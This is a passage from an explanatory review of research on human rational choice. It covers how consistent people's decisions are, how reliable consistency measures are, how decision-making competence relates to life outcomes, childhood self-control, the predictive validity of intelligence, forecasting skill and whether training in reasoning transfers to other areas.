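Few people are perfectly consistent when they make many choices. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* reports that nobody in its laboratory sample satisfied GARP exactly. But the median participant had 59 violations, compared with about 4,570 for simulated people who chose at random, and the inconsistency wasted less than 4% of the budget.

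### Who is more consistent?

The best-known study of individual differences is *Who Is (More) Rational?* by Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013). They tested 1,182 adults from an internet panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices about how to divide points between two accounts. The computer then picked one account with equal probability, and the person earned only the points in that account.

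The exchange rate between the accounts changed from one choice to the next. In one choice, for example, a person could put 50 points in the first account, 100 in the second, or any mixture on the line between those two options. A cautious person would put about 33 points in each account and a bolder one would put more in the second, and both can be perfectly consistent.

The average score on the index was 0.881. Simulated people who chose at random averaged 0.60 in a similar experiment on giving, according to *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences*. Dutch people with high incomes scored about 3 percentage points higher than those with low incomes, and people under 35 scored about 5 points higher than those over 65. Men and people with more education also scored slightly higher. But together these characteristics explained only 7% of the variance in scores, so most of the differences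 were between people of similar age, sex and background.

A person can also score 1 on this test while making obvious mistakes. Someone who always puts every point in the first account is perfectly consistent, but in the example above that means taking an even chance of 50 points when an even chance of 100 was available. Since the accounts were equally likely to pay out, a sensible person should treat them alike. To detect such mistakes, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the two accounts swapped, and recalculated the index. The average fell to 0.733.

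Choi and colleagues then compared the original scores with household wealth, using the score of whoever managed the household's finances. Among 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher (a typical distance from the average) went with about 18% more wealth, after the researchers accounted for income, education, occupation, age and family. For the median household in the sample, which had €93,000, that is about €17,000. Estimates from other versions of the analysis ranged from 15% to 19%, and changed little when the researchers also accounted for earlier income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or expected lifespan.

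That range understates the uncertainty because it reflects only the choice of statistical model. With 517 households, the margin of error around the main estimate spans roughly 3% to 33%. Intelligence could also explain part of the link. Adding scores on a three-item CRT reduced the estimate somewhat, and the panel had no full IQ test. Causation might also run the other way, if managing savings teaches people to make this kind of choice.

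Choi and colleagues argue that wealth results from many decisions in different settings, so a link between consistency and wealth suggests an ability that applies across settings. But decisions about housing alone might account for much of the link. More consistent people were more likely to own a home and kept a larger share of their wealth in it, and Dutch tax rules strongly favoured home ownership.

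### Consistency in a second task

A more direct approach is to compare a person's consistency in two tasks. Of the Dutch participants, 624 had chosen between gambles in an earlier experiment, and other researchers had used those choices to estimate how often each person picked at random instead of following a preference. The consistency index correlated only .18 with avoiding random choices, although both tasks involved money and risk. It correlated .19 with the CRT.

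Each score still predicted wealth when Choi and colleagues included both in the same analysis. The two scores could measure different skills, or both could be poor measures of the same one. Their reliability helps in judging which is more likely.

Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, examined eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants in total. In Choi and colleagues' data, scores from the two halves of the choices correlated at about .50. Spearman's formula for lengthening a test gives a reliability of about .67 for all 25 choices, though this is rough because the index isn't a sum of separate items. If the earlier experiment was equally reliable, the correlation of .18 corresponds to a true correlation of about .27, close to the corrected average of about .23 for the A-DMC's tasks.

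Nitsch and colleagues also ran experiments in which people divided imaginary money between themselves and their best friend at changing exchange rates. Each person did this in three formats: clicking on a diagram, moving a slider, and picking from a list of splits. In a first study of 53 people, agreement between scores in different formats was .07 in the first round and .36 in the second. In a larger study of 148 people with twice as many choices, it was .41 and .37.

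Consistency in one format is probably much the same trait as consistency in another, even though changing how the same problem appears on the screen can alter who looks consistent. Scores in different formats correlated at .39 on average, but even when people in the larger study repeated the task in the same format, their two scores correlated at only about .48 on average. Dividing .39 by .48 gives about .8, an estimate of how strongly the formats would correlate if scores were perfectly reliable. Most of the disagreement between formats therefore seems to come from unreliable scores.

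The trait is also moderately stable. When 97 of the participants repeated the diagram task five months later, the test-retest reliability of their scores was .51. In *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger*, people's inconsistency when hungry correlated .43 with their inconsistency when not hungry.

Nitsch and colleagues think the scores are unreliable mainly because people barely differ. If nearly everyone scores between 0.9 and 1, one careless choice can move a person from the top of the ranking to the bottom. They also let people revise some of their choices. This should have made the scores more reliable if slips were to blame, but it did not. If they are right, most people choose almost as economic theory assumes, which would leave little for a general factor of consistency to explain. The explanation fits students and online volunteers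 better than the Dutch panel, where a tenth of people scored below 0.4 and a tenth above 0.98 on the stricter index that includes mirror images.

Studies of sharing show that most people are consistent when sharing too, but not whether the same people are consistent across settings. In *For Love or Reward?*, 91% of participants satisfied GARP when dividing money with their parents and 89% when dividing it with strangers. These pass rates don't show whether the same people failed both tests. About 1% of participants would fail both if the failures were unrelated, but up to 9% could if the same people tended to fail.

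To settle the question, researchers would need to give the same people consistency tests on risk, sharing, and choices between sooner and later rewards. They would also need a large sample, because the scores are so unreliable that any real correlation would look much weaker than it is.

### Consistency and cooperation

Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos (2026), in *Rationality and Cooperation*, tested whether consistency with money predicts behaviour in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. At the University of Nottingham, 256 people first did the task with two accounts and a short test of fluid intelligence. The researchers scored consistency with the stricter index and divided the participants in each session into quarters by score. Everyone then played the game against others from the same quarter, without being told about the grouping.

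In each round, the two players earned 48 units each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. After every round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play again, so a player who defected could lose the partner's future cooperation.

The most consistent quarter of participants cooperated about as often as the others in the first round. Over the whole session, they cooperated about 21 percentage points more often and earned about 5 units more per round. By the later games, they were cooperating nearly 80% of the time, and the others about half the time.

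To explain the difference, Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues estimated which of four simple strategies best fitted each player's moves, and how often the player departed from it. One of the four is tit for tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. The model allows for two kinds of error. In an action error, the player defects when the strategy requires cooperation, or the reverse. In a transition error, the player loses track of the game, for example by failing to register that the partner has just defected.

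| Estimated error rate | Most consistent quarter, first half | Most consistent quarter, second half | Everyone else, first half | Everyone else, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action errors | 8.5% | 2.4% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| Transition errors | 2.6% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 3.8% |

The researchers conclude that consistency reduces action errors, while intelligence reduces transition errors. This would support Stanovich's view that rationality and intelligence are different. But the conclusion about intelligence rests on an earlier experiment, in which Sofianos and two other researchers grouped players by IQ. The Nottingham study reports transition errors by consistency but not by intelligence. The most consistent players also made fewer transition errors, and by the second half they made half as many as the others. Consistency was therefore associated with both kinds of error, which weakens the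 distinction the researchers draw.

The error rates are also not adjusted for intelligence, which the researchers found to be mildly correlated with consistency. And because consistent players played only with one another, the study can't separate the benefit of being consistent from the benefit of having consistent partners. Partners may matter a great deal, since one player's slip can set off a series of retaliations.

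Even so, this is some of the better evidence that consistency carries over. The money task involved no other people and no strategy, yet people's consistency in it predicted how reliably they carried out a strategy in a game. Attention and care would explain the link just as well as a special capacity for rational choice, since people do better on both tasks by avoiding slips over many similar rounds.

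### Do economic anomalies go together?

Economists have also studied patterns of choice that expected utility, their standard theory of risky choice, does not predict. The theory adds further rules to consistency. One of them, independence, implies that a person's preference between two gambles should not change when the chances of winning both are reduced by the same proportion. Suppose someone finds an 80% chance of $6 exactly as good as a certain $4. Dividing both chances by four gives a 20% chance of $6 and a 25% chance of $4, which the person should also find equally good. But such a person would typically need a prize of less than $6 to find the second pair equally good, a pattern known as the common ratio effect.

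In an experiment by Quah and co-authors (2025), departures from independence were, for the vast majority of participants, much smaller than departures from the more basic rules that people should rank options consistently and choose gambles with unambiguously better odds or prizes. Violations of independence, such as the common ratio effect, are therefore only part of why choices depart from expected utility theory.

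Dean and Ortoleva (2015), in *Is it All Connected?*, measured 11 kinds of behaviour in 190 laboratory participants. The choices about risk and uncertainty formed three groups, whereas a general tendency to behave irrationally should make all the anomalies among the 11 behaviours correlate.

| Group | Behaviours that went together |
|---|---|
| Attitudes to uncertainty | Disliking risk, disliking gambles with unknown odds, disliking gambles whose odds depend on another gamble |
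| Attitudes to losses | Weighing losses more heavily than gains, asking more to sell a gamble than one would pay for it |
| Violations of independence | The common ratio effect and a close relative, the common consequence effect |

Some links crossed these groups. People who violated independence, for example, tended to dislike risk. Violations of independence were unrelated to present bias, the tendency to become more impatient when a reward is available immediately, and behaviour in a game about trusting a stranger with money was unrelated to attitudes to risk. Intelligence explained little, though Dean and Ortoleva note that their participants may have been too similar in ability for it to matter.

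One result counts directly against a general factor. People who overestimated how well they would do compared with others were less prone to two anomalies. They were less averse to unknown odds and showed a smaller gap between their buying and selling prices. Similarly, the Italian students who were prone to the sunk-cost fallacy tended to be less over-optimistic.

Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Econographics*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, measuring 21 behaviours in a representative sample of 1,000 Americans who earned money according to their choices. They found that the behaviours were correlated in a clear and fairly simple pattern of several clusters, which they summarised as six principal components.

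These studies are only indirect tests of a rationality factor, because many of the behaviours they measure are not errors. A person who dislikes risk, or who would rather have money now than later, can still choose consistently. In the Dutch study, willingness to take risks correlated only .11 with the consistency index. A factor common to all 21 behaviours might therefore reflect people's tastes more than the quality of their decisions.

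### A general factor of risk-taking

Research on risk preference shows how much the method of measurement can affect whether a general factor appears. In 2017 Frey and colleagues applied a bifactor model to 39 measures of risk-taking. Some were questionnaires about people's attitudes or how often they took risks, and others were tasks in which people made choices. According to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, the model produced a general factor and seven narrower ones: risks with health, money, recreation, traffic and work, impulsivity, and choices between lotteries.

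The general factor accounted for 61% of the variance that the eight factors together explained. The general factor of intelligence accounts for about 40% of all the variance, so the two figures are not comparable. If the eight factors explained half of the variance in the measures, for example, the general factor would account for about 30% of the total.

The factor was stable, with a retest reliability of .85 over six months, but it mostly reflected people's self-reports. *Stability of Risk Preferences During COVID-19* notes that Frey and colleagues found a substantial gap between self-reports and behavioural tasks, which were less reliable and agreed poorly with one another. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* later compared 358 measures and also found that behavioural tasks were considerably less stable than self-reports.

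One possible reason is that people answer questionnaires about risk by consulting a general picture of themselves as cautious or daring. Their answers would then agree even if their behaviour varied between situations. Similarly, questionnaires about how carefully people think might yield a stronger general factor of rationality than tests of how well they decide, but part of that factor would reflect self-image.

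Errors can also distort measures of taste. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, analysed two large datasets. In self-reports, people with better working memory and numeracy were slightly more willing to take risks. In behavioural tasks, the average correlation between these abilities and risk-taking was zero, but it varied greatly from task to task, and the design of the choices could explain the variation. For example, someone who answers at random will take about half of the gambles on offer, which looks too cautious if most are good bets and reckless if most are bad ones. A correlation between ability and risk-taking in such a task may therefore only reflect that people with greater ability make fewer mistakes.

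## Do good decision-makers do better in different parts of life?

Good decision-makers do somewhat better in different parts of life. People who score well on decision tests report fewer bad events in several areas, and children with good self-control tend to become healthier and wealthier adults with fewer criminal convictions. But these links are weak, and success in one part of life is a poor predictor of success in another.

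### Test scores and mishaps

Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff designed the Decision Outcome Inventory (DOI) in 2007 to check whether A-DMC scores are related to what happens to people. The questionnaire lists 41 events that can result from poor decisions, from blisters caused by sunburn to bankruptcy, and respondents report which ones happened to them in the past ten years. For 35 of the events, they first answer a question about whether the event was possible, such as whether they had taken a flight they could have missed.

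The original DOI scoring gives rarer events more weight, on the assumption that they are more serious. An event's weight is the share of people who avoided it, among those who could have experienced it. About 90% of the people tested had thrown out food that went bad, so that event's weight is about .1. About 9% had declared bankruptcy, so its weight is about .9. A high score means that a person has avoided these events.

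A-DMC and DOI scores correlated .29 among 360 adults from Pittsburgh, according to *Decision Outcome Inventory (DOI)*, the UBC Sauder business school's guide to the questionnaire. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 59% of people in the better half on the A-DMC would also be in the better half on the DOI, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated.

Ability tests predicted DOI scores less well than the A-DMC did, with correlations of only .13 for matrix puzzles and .15 for reading comprehension. By Spearman's formula for removing a third variable, holding matrix scores constant lowers the A-DMC's correlation with the DOI only from .29 to .27, and holding reading scores constant lowers it to .25. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues report that the link also remained when they controlled for both tests, social class and demographic characteristics together. The A-DMC therefore predicts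 something that these ability tests mostly miss. Ritchie found this kind of evidence lacking for the CART.

### Which events, and for whom?

In *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence*, Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2015) looked at the 41 events one by one, splitting the same 360 people into halves by A-DMC score. On average, people in the lower half had experienced 32.3% of the events that were possible for them, and people in the upper half 24.8%. The table shows examples.

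| Event | Lower half on the A-DMC | Upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Evicted from a rented home | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| Power, water, gas or cable cut off for late payment | 27.9% | 4.6% |
| Quit a job after a week | 23.2% | 2.6% |
| Unplanned pregnancy | 24.5% | 9.9% |
| Spent a night in jail | 13.1% | 2.9% |
| Declared bankruptcy | 12.2% | 5.9% |
| Lost over $1,000 on a stock-market investment | 46.4% | 48.9% |
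| Got lost for more than ten minutes while driving | 60.5% | 70.6% |
| Owed over $5,000 on credit cards | 30.1% | 43.6% |

Thirty-three events were more common in the lower half and eight in the upper half. Credit card debt is the most puzzling of the eight. Perhaps banks offer larger credit limits to people with higher incomes, who also tended to score better on the A-DMC.

Social class explains a good deal of the pattern. People from poorer backgrounds had lower A-DMC scores (class and scores correlated at .52) and more bad events. Across the whole range of scores, 23 of the 41 events were significantly more common among people with lower A-DMC scores, but that number fell to 12 after Parker and colleagues controlled for age and social class. With these controls, the link with the A-DMC almost disappeared for bankruptcy and late rent payments but remained strong for eviction, where a score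 one standard deviation higher went with 72% lower odds. For the overall share of bad events, the standardised coefficient, which is comparable to a correlation, fell from −.26 to −.15.

The true effect of decision-making skill could be smaller than that, because the researchers judged social class only by the organisation through which they recruited each person, and controlling for such a rough measure removes only part of the influence of class. It could also be larger, because bad decisions can make people poor, and in that case controlling for social class removes some of the effect of decision-making.

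The 12 events that remained include foreclosure, divorce, suspension from school, speeding tickets and losing the key to one's home. Their range suggests that whatever the A-DMC measures matters in several parts of life. It doesn't show that the events cluster, for example, that people who get evicted also tend to get divorced.

In *Competence and Quality in Real-Life Decision Making*, Geisler and Allwood (2015) gave the 41-item Decision Outcomes Inventory (DOI) to 175 Swedish adults and found a reliability of .76. Working backwards from that figure with Spearman's formula for lengthening a test gives a rough estimate of the average correlation between items, about .07. This understates how far the mishaps on the list share a cause, because rare yes-or-no events can't correlate very strongly. But it means that knowing about one mishap helps very little in predicting another.

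### What the questionnaire can't show

The DOI depends on people remembering and admitting what went wrong. Parker and colleagues were surprised by how many bad events people reported, and suggested that a long list might make it easier to admit to some of them. They still wanted researchers to check some answers against independent records. Careless answers could also create a false link between A-DMC scores and reported bad outcomes, since someone who ticks boxes at random would score poorly on the A-DMC and might report rare events that never happened.

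The DOI also treats bad outcomes as evidence of bad decisions, but a divorce may be the best way out of a bad marriage, or the other spouse's choice. It doesn't record good outcomes that a person missed, so someone who never took a worthwhile risk can get an excellent score. Parker and colleagues suggested adding a scale of good outcomes.

Geisler and Allwood asked whether people who avoid these events are also more satisfied with their lives. The correlation was only .13, which in a sample of that size is consistent with a true correlation of either zero or .25. People who had avoided bad events reported fewer daily hassles, such as money troubles and conflicts with friends (a correlation of −.31). Life satisfaction depends on many things besides decisions, but it is the only one of these measures in which people judge success by their own goals, as the definition of instrumental rationality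 requires.

People's descriptions of their own habits predict DOI scores about as well as the A-DMC does. UBC Sauder's guide lists correlations of −.33 with a spontaneous decision style, −.29 with avoiding decisions, and .35 with a measure of practical coping. Some of this agreement may arise because people reported both their habits and their mishaps. If it is real, acting on a decision at the right time matters about as much as reasoning well on a test. Similarly, after two further studies, of police investigators and social workers, Geisler and Allwood recommended adding social skills and people's approach to time to the definition of decision-making competence.

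Like the DOI results, studies of younger people link better decision-making to fewer problems. In Parker and Fischhoff's 2005 study of young men, those with higher scores on the decision battery were less likely to report delinquency and drug use. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues cite a study in which lower decision-making competence at age 10 or 11 predicted more problems with other people two years later. Because competence was measured first, it is less likely that those problems caused the low scores, but a third factor, such as a difficult home, could have caused both.

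### Self-control and success in health, money and law

A study from Dunedin, New Zealand, avoids many of these weaknesses. Terrie Moffitt, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues followed all 1,037 children born in the city between April 1972 and March 1973. At age 32, 96% of those still living took part, so people whose lives had gone badly had not dropped out.

The researchers measured self-control several times between the ages of 3 and 11. Parents, teachers and trained observers rated whether a child acted without thinking, gave up easily or couldn't wait for a turn, and older children also rated themselves. The score reflected problems that persisted over the years and appeared in different settings (Moffitt, 2012, *Children's Self-Control and the Health and Wealth of their Nation*).

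Some of the outcome data came from sources that participants could not bias. Doctors and dentists examined them, laboratories tested their blood, and police supplied records of court convictions in New Zealand and Australia. People who knew them well reported on their drinking, drug use and handling of money.

In one study, children with lower self-control had worse outcomes in health, money and crime at age 32, even after the researchers accounted for IQ and family social class. They had more health problems, were more often dependent on tobacco, alcohol or drugs, saved less, and had more trouble with credit, according to Duke University's fact sheet on the study, *A gradient of childhood-self control predicts health, wealth, and public safety* (2011). The British Psychological Society reports that 43% of those with low self-control had a criminal conviction as adults, compared with 13%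 of those with high self-control.

The pattern held across the whole range of self-control, so a small group of very troubled children doesn't explain it. It was also the same among girls, children with above-average IQs and children from high-income families. Moffitt (2022) presented similar results for convictions up to age 45.

Other British data support the finding for smoking. *Childhood Self-Control Predicts Smoking Throughout Life* (Daly, Egan and colleagues, 2016) combined two national studies with 21,132 participants. Teachers' ratings of the children's self-control, made when the children were between 7 and 11, predicted who smoked decades later.

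It is less clear how self-control compares with intelligence. *The Dunedin Multidisciplinary Health and Development Study*, the Dunedin team's overview of its research, describes self-control as more important than IQ or social class for these outcomes. In a commentary on the 2011 study, the psychologist Duckworth described the predictive power of self-control as comparable to that of either. On both descriptions, self-control is a serious candidate for a trait other than intelligence that affects many parts of life.

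But there are two reasons not to treat this as evidence for a rationality factor. The first is that most rationality tests don't measure self-control. The nearest equivalent is the CART's subtest on choosing between sooner and later rewards.

The other reason is that trouble in one area can cause trouble in another. Children with low self-control were more likely to start smoking, leave school without qualifications or become teenage parents, and the researchers found that these early mistakes explained part of their poor outcomes as adults. Leaving school early, for example, can harm both income and health, so low income and poor health would go together even if the person made only one bad decision. But even among people who had done none of these things, those with low childhood self-control did worse.

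The researchers also tried to rule out family background by comparing 500 pairs of non-identical British twins. The twin with lower self-control at age 5 was more likely to smoke, do badly at school and behave antisocially by 12. Twins share parents, a home and usually a school, so none of these can explain the difference. Genes still could, because non-identical twins differ genetically. Some genes might affect self-control and, separately, the chance of addiction.

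### How far does intelligence carry over?

Intelligence is the best-studied ability that helps people in many fields. Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, combined 630 samples of American workers and trainees from between 1950 and 1985 who had all taken the same battery of ability tests. They estimated the test's validity for different jobs, meaning the correlation between scores on it and performance.

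| Complexity of the job | Observed correlation with supervisors' ratings | After correction | Corrected correlation with success in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | .28 | .50 | .62 |
| Medium | .27 | .44 | .58 |
| Low | .20 | .34 | .55 |

Intelligence predicted performance at every level of job complexity, and more strongly in more complex jobs. In jobs of medium complexity, its corrected correlation with performance was .55 for tests in which workers did a sample of the job, but .37 for records of what they produced. Intelligence thus predicts what people can do under test conditions better than what they usually do, and the same may be true of rationality tests.

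The corrections are large, and researchers dispute them. The first adjusts for unreliable ratings. Two supervisors' ratings of the same worker correlated .70 on average, so dividing .27 by the square root of .70 gives .32. The second raises the correlation from .32 to .44 by adjusting for range restriction. Employers tend to hire more able applicants, so the people in a job differ less in ability than the people who might have applied, which lowers the correlation.

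Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that earlier reviews had overdone the range correction. Most of the original studies tested existing employees who had not been hired on the basis of their test scores. Such workers differ in ability almost as much as applicants do, so little correction is needed. The revised estimate for intelligence was .31, close to the .32 above.

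Newer data give an even lower figure. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) covers 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and reports an observed correlation of .16, or .22 after correction. Critics of the lower estimates object to leaving out the range correction and ignoring how complex the jobs were. In *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) defend the continued use of ability tests in hiring and admissions.

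Even if the higher estimates are right, people can be good at one thing and poor at another. Suppose people could work in either of two unrelated jobs, and intelligence is the only shared influence on their performance. The correlation between their performance in the two jobs is the product of intelligence's correlations with each. If both of those correlations are .44, the product is .19; if both are .31, it is .10; and if both are .22, it is .05. Other shared causes, such as conscientiousness and health, would raise these figures. But if intelligence produces so little overlap, we should not expect a weaker rationality factor to produce much.

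### Forecasting as a test case

Forecasting is a useful test of rationality outside the laboratory because forecasts can be checked against what happens, and luck matters less as the number of questions grows. From 2011 to 2015 the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events in world affairs, such as a leader losing office by a certain date.

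The researchers used the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always saying 50% gives 0.25. People score better when they know how much they know, which the A-DMC's confidence task is also meant to measure.

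In the first two years, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people about 199 events. People who were accurate on some questions tended to be accurate on others, and their accuracy was consistent over time. Tetlock later reported a correlation of about .65 between forecasters' results in one year and the next, and about 70% of the "superforecasters", the top 2%, kept that status the following year. The questions changed from year to year, so their success did not come only from knowing about a particular set of events. The project put superforecasters in teams together, which may explain some of their consistency, since working in teams improved accuracy.

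Accurate forecasters tended to score higher on intelligence tests, know more about politics and be more open-minded. They also spent longer on the questions and revised their forecasts more often. Open-mindedness was also a main part of the weak rationality factor that Erceg and colleagues found.

The tournament is therefore the best evidence that good judgment carries over from one topic to another, but the topics were fairly similar. Whether the question is about an election in Africa or a border dispute in Asia, forecasters do better if they look up how often such things happen, follow the news and adjust their estimates. They could use this routine for nearly all the questions, and the volunteers had chosen to spend their free time on it. The tournament measured only epistemic rationality and gives no evidence about whether superforecasters manage their money or health unusually well.

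### Expertise that stays in its field

Research on experts suggests that much of their skill is knowledge of one subject. In a classic 1973 study of chess by William Chase and Herbert Simon, players saw a position from a real game for five seconds and then tried to reconstruct it. A master put far more of the pieces back in place than a beginner did. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did about as badly as the beginner. The master's advantage came from having learned the patterns that occur in chess games.

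In a 1986 study of decision-making under uncertainty, Stephen Ceci and Jeffrey Liker looked at 30 men who regularly went to horse races, 14 of whom were experts at predicting the odds. The experts combined many pieces of information about each horse in complicated ways, yet their average IQ was about the same as that of the other 16. The sample was very small, but the result shows that people can learn to make sophisticated judgments in one field without unusual general ability.

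Specific knowledge also appears to predict job performance better than intelligence does. *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, an article by the personnel research organisation HumRRO, reports the validities that Sackett and colleagues estimated for several methods of choosing workers. Tests of job knowledge had a validity of .40, questions about a person's background .38, and work samples .33, compared with .31 for intelligence tests.

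General ability and specific knowledge are compatible explanations of good performance, because intelligence helps people acquire knowledge. In Salgado and Moscoso's data, intelligence predicted success in training better than success on the job. A general capacity for rational thinking could work in the same way, by helping a person learn to invest or to judge medical evidence. Its influence would then be hard to see when comparing an experienced investor with a newcomer, because they would differ much more in experience than in general capacity.

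### Does being more rational make people successful?

In 2009 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that studying rationality brings little practical success. He accepted that an intelligent, scientifically literate person does far better than a very irrational one, but doubted that such a person gains much more by learning formal techniques, such as those for avoiding cognitive biases or updating beliefs by the laws of probability. He guessed that skill in these techniques correlates about .1 with success in life, and perhaps .2 in fields such as finance.

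His evidence was informal. When a fellow enthusiast asked people who had studied these techniques to describe the benefits, few replied, and most of the benefits they described weren't practical. He also saw no sign that successful people in history had formally studied reasoning. These observations prove little, since few people of any kind have studied reasoning formally.

Alexander's first reason was that a lack of willpower often holds people back, and better decisions are of little use to someone who doesn't carry them out. The Dunedin results fit this, as self-control predicted success in every area even among people of similar intelligence. Alexander also thought most people are rational enough where it matters to them, and may be careless about politics but careful in business. In many skills, trained intuition works better than explicit calculation, as it does for a pool player who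 has never studied mechanics. Finally, success depends on many other things, including social skills, appearance and luck.

Alexander's guess of .1 is lower than the DOI's correlation of .29 with the A-DMC, and a little lower than the .15 that remained after Parker and colleagues controlled for age and social class. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Alexander was writing about skill beyond the ordinary level and about achievements such as money and status. The DOI measures how well people avoid trouble, where competence may help more. If his guess is right, about 53% of people in the more rational half would be in the more successful half.

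One reply was that the most successful people are a misleading group to study. If people could get very rich only by winning a lottery, every very rich person would have made the bad bet of buying tickets, while people who didn't buy any would be better off on average. More rational people would then stand out mainly by having fewer disasters, as they do in the DOI.

Another reply was that rationality matters more in groups. A company can adopt the best idea of any of its members, and small advantages in judgment can accumulate over years. Supporters of this view pointed to successful companies that rely heavily on data. But these examples leave out the companies that reasoned just as carefully and failed, so they can't show that good reasoning caused the success.

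The reply that most influenced Alexander was about medicine. Some doctors had used formal reasoning about evidence to find out which treatments work, and patients benefited even though many other doctors ignored the results. Alexander agreed that this was a practical success, and concluded that such gains look more like small yearly improvements in productivity than extraordinary personal achievement.

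## Does learning to decide well in one area carry over to others?

People who learn a general rule of reasoning can often apply it to topics the lesson didn't cover, at least for a few weeks. There is much less evidence that learning to avoid one kind of error helps people avoid errors that call for a different rule.

### Why correlations can't answer the question

Psychologists call it "transfer" when training on some tasks improves people's performance on tasks they did not practise. Correlations don't measure transfer, because they describe differences between people rather than changes within a person. Suppose that a course raises everyone's score on a framing test by five points. The differences between people stay the same, so the test's correlation with every other test does too, whether scores on those tests also rose by five points or didn't change.

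A general factor of rationality therefore wouldn't guarantee transfer. Taller people tend to weigh more, but putting on weight doesn't make anyone taller. Transfer could also happen without a general factor. If hardly anyone knows a rule that would help with two tests, scores on them may be unrelated, yet teaching everyone the rule would raise both.

### Early doubts about transfer

Schools long taught Latin and geometry partly because educators believed these subjects strengthen the mind in general. In 1901 the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested this kind of claim by training people to estimate the areas of rectangles. The practice helped much less when the same people judged larger rectangles or other shapes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that a skill carries over from one task to another only to the extent that the tasks share elements.

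Research has mostly found that training in one area does little to improve ability in others. In 2017 Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed experiments on training in chess, music and working memory. The average gains in general ability and schoolwork were small, and close to zero when the comparison group also did something engaging.

But unlike some other subjects, chess and music lessons don't teach rules for weighing evidence. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, argued that psychologists had rejected the older idea on scant evidence. They studied graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry, and found that training in psychology and medicine greatly improved students' statistical reasoning about everyday events, whereas training in chemistry made no difference. Psychologists and doctors have to draw conclusions from people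 who vary a great deal, which chemists need to do less often.

### Teaching one statistical rule

Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught people the law of large numbers, which implies that a large random sample is a better guide to a population than a small one. Their 347 participants were adults and high school students from New Jersey. Some read an explanation of the rule and watched an experimenter draw gumballs from an urn, some read three worked examples, and some did both. The rest received no training or read only a one-sentence definition.

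Everyone then answered 15 questions about everyday situations. In one, Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which pays better. The researchers counted an answer as statistical if it used an idea such as chance or sample size.

Without training, 42% of answers were statistical, and the definition alone raised this only to 44%. Either kind of lesson raised it to about 55%, and both together, which took 25 minutes, raised it to 64%. The share of statistical answers that used the idea correctly also rose, from 54% to 71%.

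The worked examples all dealt with objectively measurable things, such as sports results. But people improved just as much on questions about lotteries and about personal impressions, such as which college a student would like. In a second experiment, 166 undergraduates studied examples of one of these three types, and no group did especially well on the type it had studied.

Transfer was easier in these experiments because people took the test immediately after the lesson and the instructions mentioned that the law of large numbers might help. In a later study, Fong and Nisbett tested students two weeks after a similar lesson. The students did better on the topic they had studied than on a new one, but they still outperformed untrained students on the new one.

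Fong and colleagues tried to remove the hint by disguising the test. They telephoned 193 men taking an introductory statistics course at the University of Michigan, half in the first week of term and half in the last, and said they were surveying opinions about sports. One question asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A good statistical answer is that an exceptional first year is partly luck. Of the men called at the start of term, 16% gave a statistical answer, compared with 37% of those called at the end. On a similar question about batting averages, the figures were 50% and 70%.

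But the course made no difference on two other questions. The study also had no comparison group of students who weren't taking statistics, so other things the men learned that term may have contributed.

A third experiment suggests why people often fail to use a rule they know. A traveller has an excellent meal at a restaurant, but later meals there are usually disappointing. Only 5% of students who had never studied statistics explained this statistically, compared with 80% of a group made up almost entirely of PhD scientists. When the traveller instead couldn't read the menu and picked dishes by dropping a pencil on it, half of the untrained students gave a statistical explanation. Many of them evidently had a rough idea of the rule but didn't see that it applied to restaurants. The pencil version did not improve the quality of their statistical answers, which depended on training.

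Truong (2022) found similar transfer for the rule behind the Linda problem in a master's thesis that repeated and extended a 1989 experiment. People learned to use Venn diagrams, which show groups as overlapping circles, and the training carried over even when Truong hid its purpose.

### Teaching people to ignore sunk costs

In *Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life* (1990), Richard Larrick, James Morgan and Richard Nisbett used the same approach for cost-benefit rules, randomly assigning people with no background in economics to brief training. The training changed how people reasoned and what they reported doing. The self-reports are weak evidence, because people who have just learned that it is sensible to walk out of a dull film may be more likely to say they do.

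*Who Uses the Cost-Benefit Rules of Choice?* (Larrick, Nisbett and Morgan, 1993), by the same researchers, found that training was associated with recognising when the sunk-cost principle applies and with applying it, according to Bruine de Bruin and colleagues. This could be because people who already think in terms of costs are more likely to study economics. Random assignment rules out that explanation for the results of the 1990 experiment.

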